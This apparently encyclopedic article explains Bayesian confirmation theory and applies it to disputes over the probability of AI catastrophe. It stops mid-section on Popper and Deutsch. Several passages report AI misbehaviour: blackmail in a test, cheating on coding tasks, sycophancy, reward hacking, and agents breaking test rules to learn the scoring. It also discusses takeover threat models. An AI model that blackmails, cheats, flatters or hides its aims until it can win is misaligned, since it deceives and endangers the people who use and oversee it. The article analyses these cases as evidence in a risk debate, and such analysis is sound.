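# Bayesian confirmation theory and the dispute over AI risk probabilities

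## How evidence changes a credence in Bayesian confirmation theory

Bayesian confirmation theory is a philosophical account of when evidence supports a hypothesis, and by how much. On this account, people believe things to different degrees, which the theory expresses as numbers from 0 to 1 called credences. Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. Many people who put a number on the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence reason this way, and their critics object either to the theory or to its use for this risk.

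The theory is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on chances was published posthumously in 1763. Few students of scientific method followed him for most of the next two centuries. Norton (2011), in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes the rival approaches: John Stuart Mill's methods for finding causes by comparing cases, the older idea that a hypothesis earns support when the observed facts follow from it, and Karl Popper's denial that any logic of induction exists. Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) turned philosophers towards probability. Carnap hoped that logic alone would determine how probable evidence makes a hypothesis. That project failed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, today's theory came largely from keeping the probabilities and reinterpreting them as degrees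 of belief.

The standard defence of Bayesian confirmation theory is Colin Howson and Peter Urbach's *Scientific Reasoning* (third edition, 2005). Urbach and Howson (1991) summarise their case in *Bayesian reasoning in science*, arguing that the approach has a sound foundation in logic and that, unlike its main rivals, it handles both deterministic and statistical theories. The best-known critical examination is John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). Earman doubts that people who start with very different credences must end in agreement, as discussed below.

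### Credence, conditional probability and updating

A credence is a fact about a person, which Strevens (2012) describes in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory* as something like a level of expectation. Someone with a low credence in rain, for example, is surprised when it rains. A credence differs from a frequency, which is the share of cases in which something happens, although a known frequency may guide a person's credence.

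Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. There are three:

- No proposition has a probability below 0.
- A proposition that is bound to be true has probability 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

It follows that the credences in a hypothesis H and in its denial, not-H, add up to 1. To these axioms Bayesians add a definition. The conditional probability of H given E is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E:

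P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Suppose an engineer suspects that a machine has slipped out of alignment. Call this H, and let her credence in it be 0.10. A misaligned machine scratches 80 per cent of the parts it makes and an aligned one scratches 40 per cent. She is about to inspect one part, and E is the proposition that it has a scratch. So P(E|H) = 0.8 and P(E|not-H) = 0.4, and her credences divide like this:

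| | Scratch (E) | No scratch (not-E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned (H) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Aligned (not-H) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

If she finds a scratch, only the first column is still possible. Misalignment takes up 0.08 of that column's 0.44, which is about 0.18. If she finds no scratch, it takes up 0.02 of 0.56, or about 0.036. Bayes' theorem is the same calculation in symbols:

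P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.8 × 0.10 / 0.44 ≈ 0.18

The theorem relates credences she holds at one moment, before she looks. To learn from what she sees, she needs a further rule, conditionalization. When she learns E and nothing else, her new credence in H should equal her old conditional credence, P(H|E). Her credence before the evidence, 0.10, is the prior, and her credence afterwards, 0.18, is the posterior. If the light is poor and she ends up only 90 per cent sure of the scratch, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of the rule applies. Her new credence should then be the weighted average of the posteriors with and without the scratch, 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.036, or about 0.17.

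The conditional credence must reflect everything the person already knows. Strevens illustrates this with the hypothesis that a room contains at least two philosophy professors. Seeing Professor Wittgenstein there counts against the hypothesis for an observer who knows that he walks out whenever another philosopher comes in, though it would otherwise seem to support it.

Odds make the arithmetic easier. The odds on H are its probability divided by the probability of not-H, and they change by a simple multiplication:

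P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The term in square brackets that contains E is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a stated rival is true. For a scratch, the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the engineer's prior odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, which is again a credence of 0.18. For a clean part, the ratio is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, so the odds drop to 1 to 27.

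### Raising a probability and making it high

The scratch confirms misalignment, but the machine is still probably aligned, at odds of more than four to one. In ordinary English, "the evidence confirms it" suggests that the matter is nearly settled, so it is easy to confuse raising a hypothesis's probability with making it probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of a very rare disease. A positive test may raise the probability that the patient has it many times over and still leave that probability low. The same test lowers the probability that the patient is healthy, but that probability stays high.

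How to measure the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis is less settled. One could subtract the prior from the posterior, which gives the scratch a value of 0.08. But the same scratch raises a colleague's credence from 0.50 to 0.67, a difference of 0.17. The likelihood ratio is 2 for both people, which is a reason to prefer it when the aim is to separate the effect of the evidence from each person's prior.

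The separation is complete only if the rival hypothesis gives the evidence a definite probability. Often "not-H" covers several possibilities. Suppose the engineer's 0.4 was an average. An aligned machine with a sharp blade scratches 30 per cent of parts, one with a blunt blade scratches 90 per cent, and she puts the chance of a sharp blade at five in six. A colleague who is 90 per cent sure that an aligned machine would have a blunt blade gets 0.84 for P(E|not-H). For him the likelihood ratio is below 1, and the scratch is weak evidence against misalignment. Both have calculated correctly. People with different priors over the rivals can disagree about whether evidence supports a hypothesis or counts against it, as well as how strongly.

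### Conservation of expected evidence

Before inspecting the part, the engineer can work out what she expects to believe afterwards. She gives a 0.44 chance to ending at 0.18 and a 0.56 chance to ending at 0.036. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, exactly her present credence. This is no accident of the numbers. For any H and E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

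The proof uses the definition of conditional probability, by which the first product equals P(H and E) and the second equals P(H and not-E). Those two propositions cannot both be true, and H is true exactly when one of them is, so by the third axiom their probabilities sum to P(H). This result is called conservation of expected evidence. It means that one's current credence in H equals the average credence one expects to have after learning whether E is true.

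On the Bayesian account, if evidence E would confirm a hypothesis H, the absence of E must disconfirm H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist treats a child's report of abuse as confirming the father's guilt, but would also have treated a denial as confirming it, reasoning that violence had frightened the child into silence. If the probability of guilt was high to begin with, it could stay high after either response, but the two responses cannot both raise it.

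The possible increases and decreases in a credence must also balance when each is weighted by its probability. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of seeing a confirming observation can raise their credence only a little when it arrives, and must be ready to lower it a lot if it doesn't. Likewise, someone who confidently expects next year's evidence to make them more worried ought to be more worried now. These requirements concern how a person's present credences fit with their planned ones, so someone with badly mistaken likelihoods can satisfy the theorem as well as an expert.

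### Dutch books and the choice of a prior

Why should credences obey the axioms at all? The best-known argument comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked it out independently, and it runs through betting. Suppose that a person with a credence of 0.10 in H regards $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and will buy or sell at that price. Now take someone whose credences are 0.10 in H and 0.95 in not-H, which add up to more than 1. A bookmaker sells this person a ticket on each:

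| | Gain if H is true | Gain if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| $100 ticket on H, bought for $10 | +$90 | −$10 |
| $100 ticket on not-H, bought for $95 | −$95 | +$5 |
| Both together | −$5 | −$5 |

The buyer loses $5 whatever happens. If the credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.10 and 0.80, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets for $90 and collected $100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and similar sets exist for credences that violate the other axioms. Credences that obey all the axioms, which Bayesians call coherent, do not allow a Dutch book.

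Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, objects to linking belief with betting because people have credences about many propositions on which nobody will ever offer them a bet, and they can protect themselves by turning down some combinations of bets. Strevens adds that the second axiom is too demanding, because giving probability 1 to everything that must be true would require knowing every theorem of logic. These objections refute the claim that incoherent people are certain to lose money. They are weaker against the more modest claim, which Glymour accepts, that coherent credences are one way to avoid a certain kind of absurdity, though perhaps not the only one.

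Even a successful argument of this kind would cover only the credences a person holds at one time. Strevens illustrates this by imagining a mind made up of moments from different people's thinking. Its credences would satisfy the axioms at each instant, but the changes from one instant to the next would make no sense. To justify conditionalization, a Bayesian has to add a premise connecting a person's earlier and later credences.

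Coherence also doesn't determine the prior. The bookmaker can't guarantee a profit against the engineer's credences of 0.10 and 0.90, but the same is true of 0.60 and 0.40, or 0.001 and 0.999. After one scratch, people with those three priors have credences of 0.18, 0.75 and 0.002, and all of them have followed the rules. This is called the problem of the priors. Permissive Bayesians accept the result and say that coherence is the only firm constraint on a rational person's credences. Impermissive Bayesians look for further principles that narrow the choice, in some versions to a single correct prior.

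Spreading credence evenly over the possibilities can rule out learning from experience, although it looks like a natural principle of that sort. Norton recounts how Carnap ran into this problem when he tried a version of it. If three parts are each either scratched or clean, an even spread gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of one eighth. Once the first two parts turn out to be scratched, two sequences remain, and the probability that the third is scratched is still one half. The result would be the same with a thousand parts. Carnap had to change the weights to favour sequences in which the parts resemble one another.

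Norton also argues that the probability axioms leave no way to express plain ignorance about both H and not-H. The credences in the two must sum to 1, so a low credence in one requires a high credence in the other.

Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, accepts that priors have no independent justification and argues that this is as it should be. David Hume showed in the eighteenth century that observations alone cannot justify a conclusion about the unobserved. Such a conclusion also requires an assumption that favours some possibilities over others, and in a Bayesian argument that assumption is in the prior. Howson compares the theory to deductive logic, which can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises but not that the premises are true. On this view, a posterior of 0.18 is correct only relative to a prior of 0.10. Howson's position is consistent, but it gives up a good deal,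 because the theory may offer no way to settle a disagreement between two people who have the same evidence but different priors.

### When shared evidence brings people together

Bayesians usually answer that the disagreement will not last. Suppose three engineers with different priors watch the same machine, which is in fact misaligned. Exactly 80 per cent of its parts come out scratched, and the parts are independent of one another given the machine's state. Each scratched part doubles the odds on H, and each clean part cuts them to a third.

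| Prior | After 10 parts | After 20 parts | After 40 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.998 |

Convergence theorems generalise the result in the table. If people with different priors share enough evidence, they will almost certainly come to agree on the truth, but this depends heavily on certain conditions being met.

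The true hypothesis must start with a probability above zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero, so an engineer who gives misalignment a probability of zero will keep it there whatever the evidence. This requirement also applies to hypotheses that no one has thought of. As Strevens observes, the theorems assume that the truth is among the options from the beginning, and they do not show that anyone will think of it.

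The evidence must also discriminate between the hypotheses. If aligned and misaligned machines scratched the same share of parts, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and no engineer would ever move from her prior. All three engineers in the table agree on the likelihoods, 0.8 and 0.4, but when people disagree about the likelihoods too, more evidence can move their credences further apart. Strevens imagines one person who thinks a benevolent god would have made the earth a paradise and another who thinks such a god would have made it a hard test of faith. Each new catastrophe lowers the first person's credence in the god and raises the second's.

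Some theorems guarantee eventual agreement even between people who assign different likelihoods, but Earman showed that these theorems rely on strong assumptions. They require what he called observational distinguishability: for any two competing hypotheses, some possible piece of evidence must be true if one hypothesis is true and false if the other is. Such evidence would refute one of the hypotheses, so differences over likelihoods would no longer matter. In many real disputes, no such evidence is available.

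Earman also complained of the theorems' "narcissistic character". They establish that each Bayesian, judging by their own credences, should be nearly certain of reaching the truth. Glymour made the same point about an earlier theorem of Leonard Savage's, and thought the theorem gave non-Bayesians no reason to become Bayesians. Belot (2013) sharpened the worry with a mathematical example in which an agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number. Every Bayesian agent would fail to converge to the truth on infinitely many sequences.

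Convergence can be slow. The engineer who began at 0.001 was still below one half after 20 parts, and for any fixed amount of evidence, a sufficiently extreme prior will outweigh it. People who share likelihoods can expect their credences to keep moving closer, but for people who don't, the theorems guarantee only eventual agreement, with no indication of when. The convergence results are therefore strongest for repeated observations of one process under agreed models. They offer little assurance when evidence is scarce or each side interprets it under different assumptions.

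### Evidence that is already known

Glymour's most influential objection concerns facts that everyone knew before the hypothesis came along. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, whose point of closest approach to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century. Physicists found the argument very powerful, and Copernicus and Newton had argued from old observations in the same way. On the Bayesian account, it seems, none of these arguments should have had any force. If E is already certain, P(E) = 1, and P(E|T) = 1 for any theory T that has a probability above zero. Bayes' theorem then gives

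P(T|E) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T)

and the evidence leaves the theory exactly where it was. Replying that nobody is ever quite certain of anything does not help much. If T implies E and the credence in E is already 0.99, becoming certain of E moves a credence in T from 0.10 only to about 0.101.

One Bayesian response is to use the credence that people *would* have had in E if they had not known it. This works for a coin that someone has just tossed, because there was a time before the toss when nobody knew the result. Glymour doubts that it works for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb got a substantially larger value around 1890, and Eric Doolittle confirmed the figure only in 1912, by a method that avoided a mathematical gap in the earlier ones. Confidence grew in stages, so no single date gives the credence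 people had before they knew E. Glymour adds that if this response were right, physicists would have to study the history of astronomy before they could judge the evidence for relativity.

In a 1983 paper on old evidence and logical omniscience, Garber argued that Einstein did learn something in 1915, namely that his theory implies the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A real scientist does not see all the consequences of a theory at once, so discovering one can change a credence even when the fact itself is old. Glymour had considered this idea and thought it correct in a sense, but he concluded that the support then comes entirely from the logical connection between theory and evidence, and degrees of belief merely reflect it. Others object that Garber's approach answers a different question, because physicists today, who have long known of the implication, still count Mercury's orbit as evidence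 for relativity. Howson rejected the approach entirely and maintained that the ordinary Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution.

A third group of replies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links to James Hawthorne and Nevin Climenhaga, starts from the likelihoods. How probable a hypothesis makes an observation depends on the content of the hypothesis, whether or not anyone has made the observation. A misaligned machine scratches 80 per cent of its parts even after the engineer has seen this one. She can therefore compare 0.8 with 0.4 for a scratch she already knows about, and do the same for an explanation she thinks of only afterwards. This comes closest to what scientists do when they weigh a new theory against old data, and it explains why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence. However, the probabilities in the calculation are no longer anyone's actual credences.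 A person who already knows the data can also raise a hypothesis's probability by adding assumptions until it fits them, which was impossible when E was treated as certain. A Bayesian has to prevent this by giving the added assumptions low priors.

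## What counts as evidence for or against AI catastrophe

Bayesian reasoning entered the debate about AI largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Starting in 2007, he published a long series of essays on evidence and belief, which became core reading on the discussion site LessWrong. Members of that site's community often call themselves rationalists, and many also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

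In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, argued that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign. Yudkowsky criticises this argument in one of his essays. Warren's reasoning violates conservation of expected evidence in the same way as the forensic psychiatrist's, and the same test applies to Yudkowsky's own claims about AI.

### From Bayes' theorem to a probability of catastrophe

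Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called the general approach the "Bayesian mindset" in 2021. People who adopt it assign probabilities to uncertain claims and values to possible outcomes, then lean towards the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky treated this as an ideal to approximate and discussed its benefits and drawbacks.

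One effective altruist objected that a theory of ideal reasoners gives little guidance to people who don't yet know what the possibilities are. A newcomer to poker, for example, should ask about the rules before assigning probabilities to anyone's hand. The objection matters for AI because forecasters disagree about what kind of system they are forecasting.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for Open Philanthropy, tried to set out the possibilities in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The definition of conditional probability allows these figures to be multiplied:

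| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and act | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
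| The problem grows until humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"Aligned" here means that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. The method makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but modest disagreements compound. Someone who gives each of the first five premises ten percentage points more, and is certain of the sixth, gets about 13 per cent. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophes that bypass any of the premises would have to be added separately.

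Carlsmith soon decided that his estimate of 5 per cent was too low and more than doubled it. Dividing 5 per cent by the 65 per cent he had assigned to the first premise gives a risk of about 8 per cent if advanced systems arrive. He realised that he expected to be more frightened than an 8 per cent risk would warrant when he actually faced machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion.

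### How much more worried a person can expect to become

Carlsmith had noticed people becoming much more worried each time a company released a better model, even when they had expected AI to improve. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argued that this is a mistake, because people who can see an improvement coming should already have taken it into account.

Conservation of expected evidence sets a limit on how much more worried a person can expect to become. Let c be today's credence in catastrophe and let X be the credence on some later date, which is still unknown. The average of X, weighted by probability, must equal c. Since X can't be negative, the cases in which it reaches some level x or higher contribute at least x times their probability to that average:

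c ≥ x × P(X ≥ x), and therefore P(X ≥ x) ≤ c / x

Someone whose credence is 1 per cent today can therefore give at most a 10 per cent chance to having a credence of 10 per cent or more on a given later date. If they gave it a 20 per cent chance, those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future credences to at least 2 per cent. The limit is reached only if the person expects to end at exactly 10 per cent or at zero. Carlsmith states the bound for *ever* reaching the higher figure. This also holds, because a person could decide in advance to stop when their credence first reached 10 per cent, and their credence at stopping would still have to average 1 per cent.

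The same limit applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99 per cent sure of catastrophe can assign at most a 1 per cent chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99 per cent.

The bound still allows someone to predict the direction of a change. In Carlsmith's example, a boat is on a river with an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill the passenger. The risk of death is now 8 per cent, and the passenger expects it to rise to 10 per cent when no reassuring sign appears on the bank. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe may similarly have good reason to expect a small increase in worry before a larger decrease. A jump to 50 per cent would need evidence that the person had not expected.

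Carlsmith cautions that the bound assumes people trust their later judgement, which someone with a fear of flying shouldn't do on the plane. It also applies to a complete set of planned credences, which nobody has. He imagines someone who, pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, first says one in 10^50 and then one in 10^40. It would be silly to say this person must have received evidence that had seemed almost impossible a moment before. When an earlier number was simply wrong, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and correcting it. The bound is most useful for checking a very low or very high credence before events test it.

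### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

By 2025, the dispute could draw on observed AI behaviour. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that training gives AI systems motives that nobody can predict, and that these motives would be fatal to humans in a system much more capable than we are. An online appendix to the book lists reported misbehaviour: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts such cases, and that these cases conflict with the view that it is easy to make AI nice.

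The best-known reply is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, whose own work critics had called dangerous. They argue that all these behaviours are distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and a model that learned from human writing might do so too. They therefore treat the behaviours as evidence for "human drives" and against alien ones.

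Each side compares the hypothesis of alien drives with a different rival hypothesis. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. The evidence in both calculations is the whole list of misbehaviour. In the first, alien and human-like drives make that evidence equally probable. In the second, human-like drives make it more probable, as Barnett and his co-authors maintain.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood if both kinds of drive fit equally | Posterior | Likelihood if human-like drives fit better | Posterior |
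|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Human-like drives | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| AI is easily made nice | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The likelihood ratio between alien drives and easy niceness is 4 in the first calculation and 3 in the second, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right about that comparison. The ratio between alien and human-like drives is 1 in the first and 2/3 in the second, so the evidence does not favor alien drives over human-like ones. Even in the second calculation, the credence in alien drives rises slightly because the credence in easy niceness falls so much. But for a person who began with 0.70 on human-like drives and only 0.10 on easy niceness, the credence in alien drives would fall to 0.16. Whether the list confirms the theory of alien drives therefore depends on how probable one thought each rival was beforehand.

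Knowing the source of an AI system's drives also does not settle how dangerous the system is. One commenter on a reader's Effective Altruism Forum repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be disastrous as well. S.K., who annotated the essay on LessWrong, wrote that if AI systems have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than preventing Germans from embracing Nazism. Barnett and his co-authors are much less worried, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AI systems that are morally similar to them. If human-like drives carry a substantial risk of their own, the misbehaviour can raise the probability of catastrophe while lowering the probability of alien drives.

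S.K. also offers a case that might separate the two kinds of drive. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, and Claude models have shown a similar fixation, which is hard to explain as ordinary human motivation. Such an odd habit more plausibly has a high likelihood ratio than cheating does, because researchers had seen cheating long before. Another commenter on the forum cites a 1998 paper in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalized for riding away from it, and so learned to ride in circles. Anyone familiar with that literature would have expected trained systems to exploit badly designed rewards, whatever they thought about extinction.

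Chatbots usually behave well. Barnett and colleagues note that millions of people use them every day in situations absent from the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendliness is weak evidence about a model's motives, since its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett's group objects that the same reasoning would make a colleague's home-made cookies compatible with a plot to poison the office. That is true, but the example depends on priors. A careful poisoner is about as likely as a generous colleague to bring cookies. We dismiss the possibility of poison because we know from experience that few colleagues are murderers, and nobody has comparable experience of highly capable AI.

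If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as evidence for their view, they must still count good behaviour as evidence against it. With the first set of numbers above, misbehaviour favours alien drives over easy niceness by 4 to 1, so a clean record would have favoured easy niceness by the same ratio (0.8 to 0.2). Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, and comments that this is "not how it works".

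### Is the theory of doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett and his co-authors argue more broadly that a theory about today's training methods should have testable consequences for today's systems, though they don't ask for an existing superintelligence as proof. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models and then described each new development as compatible with what they already believed.

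The complaint predates the book. The LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* suggested that OpenAI make public, testable claims about its ability to control AI, so that a failure would be impossible to deny. The commenter 1a3orn replied that people worried about catastrophe could make surprising predictions of their own without waiting for OpenAI. He thought their failure to do so reflected badly on their reasoning.

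The main reply is that falsifiability is relative to a rival theory and applies equally to both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has argued this at length. He says that people worried about AI catastrophe predicted years ago that AI would become general and agentic, and that companies would race to build it at the expense of safety. Those predictions could have failed, and they distinguish the worriers from people who expected AI to stall or remain a simple tool, but not from someone who expected the same powerful AI and thought it would turn out well. If two theories make the same predictions up to now, the evidence so far favours neither, and the optimist's theory is as untested as the pessimist's.

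Kokotajlo is right about likelihood ratios, though "falsifiable" usually means something else. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, so a theory can be falsifiable even when its denial is not. For example, a single sighting would refute the claim that a comet will never return, but no finite wait could refute the claim that it someday will. The absence of evidence that discriminates between two theories is symmetric, however, so a Bayesian who hears that doom is unfalsifiable should ask what it is being compared with.

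Critics on LessWrong made a strong argument that if a detailed understanding of intelligence supports 99 per cent confidence in catastrophe, it should also support some confident and unusual predictions about earlier events. An astronomer who foresaw an asteroid impact, for example, could say where in the sky to look. Some defenders of such confidence reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as a novice can be sure of losing to a chess engine without knowing its moves. But chess has fixed rules and a single opponent trying to win, and the two sides disagree partly about whether advanced AI would put humanity in a similar contest.

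The demand is therefore reasonable when made of someone who is nearly certain. It has much less force against someone at 5 or 10 per cent, who may not know which theory is right. People who say that experience has made them more confident of doom should be able to say which observations would have made them less confident, because if some observations raised their credence, others would have lowered it. If they instead changed their minds by noticing consequences of facts they already knew, as in Garber's account of Einstein and Mercury, they should give an argument rather than a prediction.

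### When rival theories fit the same history

In 2026 a LessWrong contributor who accepts Bayesian methods argued that such disagreements may be impossible to resolve at present. He calls a probability "canonical" if, given the available evidence, it stays roughly the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks. He argues that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are not canonical. Two theories may describe the past equally well and differ only about what happens once AI becomes extremely powerful. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so Bayes' theorem barely changes their odds. With a ratio of 1.1, a credence of 0.50 becomes 0.52 and one of 0.01 becomes 0.011.

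More data may not settle the dispute, because people with different frameworks can revise their probabilities in opposite directions after the same observation. If a model finds thousands of software flaws, one person may see a dangerous new ability and another a chance to repair the software. Existential catastrophe is also hard to define. Some writers define it as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite stretch of history can establish that a loss is permanent. Any usable definition needs a cut-off, and people with different theories will choose different ones.

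Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a version of the first problem. They distinguish the period before AI can overpower humanity from the period after, and say that methods tested only in the earlier period must work on the first try in the later one. If a dangerous system would behave well until it could win, its good behaviour before then would be very weak evidence of safety. Barnett and colleagues deny that the divide is sharp. They point out that Microsoft is neither easy to shut down nor able to conquer the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range in which engineers can find and correct faults. They cite the growing controllability of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that such correction works.

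One commenter objected to the non-canonical argument, saying that everyday evidence strongly favors some theories over others. The commenter reasoned that people who argue about AI catastrophe appeal to theories of algorithms, economics and politics, and that ordinary facts bear on all of these, so an ideal reasoner could learn a lot from them. The contributor replied that the amount of evidence does not matter if both complete theories, including their assumptions about algorithms and economics, fit all of it.

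His conclusion follows from his premise, but the premise is hard to satisfy. Two theories have a likelihood ratio near 1 only if they gave nearly the same probabilities to everything that has happened. That is unlikely for theories people stated in advance. Adding assumptions afterwards makes it easier, but a Bayesian should give the resulting theory a lower prior. The argument is more convincing for the narrow question of how systems will behave once nobody can stop them. He proposes a practical remedy in which rivals agree beforehand on an observable precursor, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on which way it would shift their probabilities.

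### Who has to argue for a prior

If evidence moves the odds so little, the prior matters a great deal. Effective altruists sometimes argue that even a small prior is enough, because a 1 per cent chance of an enormous loss is an enormous expected loss. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad, who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, calls one form of this reasoning the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks that several claims behind the case for reducing existential risk are initially implausible and poorly supported. They include the claim that AI poses a significant near-term threat, and the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will later fall and stay very low. He says that assigning such a claim a probability of 1 per cent without new arguments does nothing to support it, and that one can almost always invent more high-stakes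 possibilities and assign them 1 per cent too.

Thorstad's main example was a passage by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who replied that Thorstad had misread it. Yetter Chappell had used 1 per cent to illustrate how expected value works and to warn against ignoring every possibility except the most likely one. He also rejected Thorstad's view of the burden of proof. He argued that reasonable people disagree about what is implausible to begin with, so neither side can treat its own prior as the default and demand that the other do all the arguing.

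Thorstad is right that writing down a number is not an argument, but this applies to tiny numbers too. Carlsmith mentions that Thorstad once favoured a probability of one in five million for AI catastrophe, and later thought even that too high. By the bound derived above, someone who holds that probability can allow at most a 0.01 per cent chance of their estimate ever reaching 0.2 per cent. They must therefore be very confident about what the coming years of AI research will reveal. Carlsmith also reports that Thorstad doubts whether estimating this risk makes methodological sense at all, which is a better defence of his position.

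### Tests that could separate the theories

The dispute between Barnett and his co-authors and Yudkowsky and Soares has testable consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced a taste for ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors reply that evolution acts only on genes, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a network, more like learning in a human brain. If Barnett and his co-authors are right, the values that developers train into a model should usually carry over to new situations.

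Researchers could train a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then put it in a very different situation where it could gain by cheating. Good behaviour there would be more probable if Barnett and his co-authors are right than if Yudkowsky and Soares are. If the training changed the model's behaviour only in cases like those it had practised on, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares, but it would fall far short of showing that the model had a motive to kill people.

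Suppose a group of AI agents broke the rules of a test to learn how the examiners scored it. That would be evidence against the idea that AI is easy to make nice. It would be weaker evidence about whether the agents' drives are alien or human-like, because people taking a test often want to know that too.

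## Whether theories and the future of knowledge can have probabilities

A Bayesian would use tests like these to shift credence from one theory to another. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper object that theories have no probabilities for evidence to raise. Some of them add that nobody can put a probability on the future of civilisation, since it depends on discoveries not yet made. These two claims need separate arguments. A person's p(doom), their credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, concerns an event, not a scientific theory, so it could make sense even if theories had no probabilities.

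### Theories as conjectures

Popper called his view critical rationalism. People guess at how the world works, look for errors in their guesses by argument and experiment, and provisionally keep the ones that survive. Popper held that nothing justifies a theory or makes it probable. He thought this removed Hume's problem of induction, because scientists who never claim to have justified a theory don't need a rule for justifying one.

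The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, is the best-known living advocate of this approach. *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (Deutsch, 2016) treats a scientific theory as a conjectured explanation that states what exists, how it behaves and how that produces what we observe. An explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to account for the facts in question, conflicts with explanations that are otherwise good, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. Scientists reject most theories on these grounds without running an experiment.

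When an experiment conflicts with a theory that has no good rival, scientists have a problem to work on but have not refuted the theory. If a rival explains both the old and the new results well, they can tentatively treat the theory as refuted. According to Deutsch, a result that agrees with the theory doesn't support it, because it is only one more fact for the theory to explain. Such a result can help the theory only by creating a problem for a rival.

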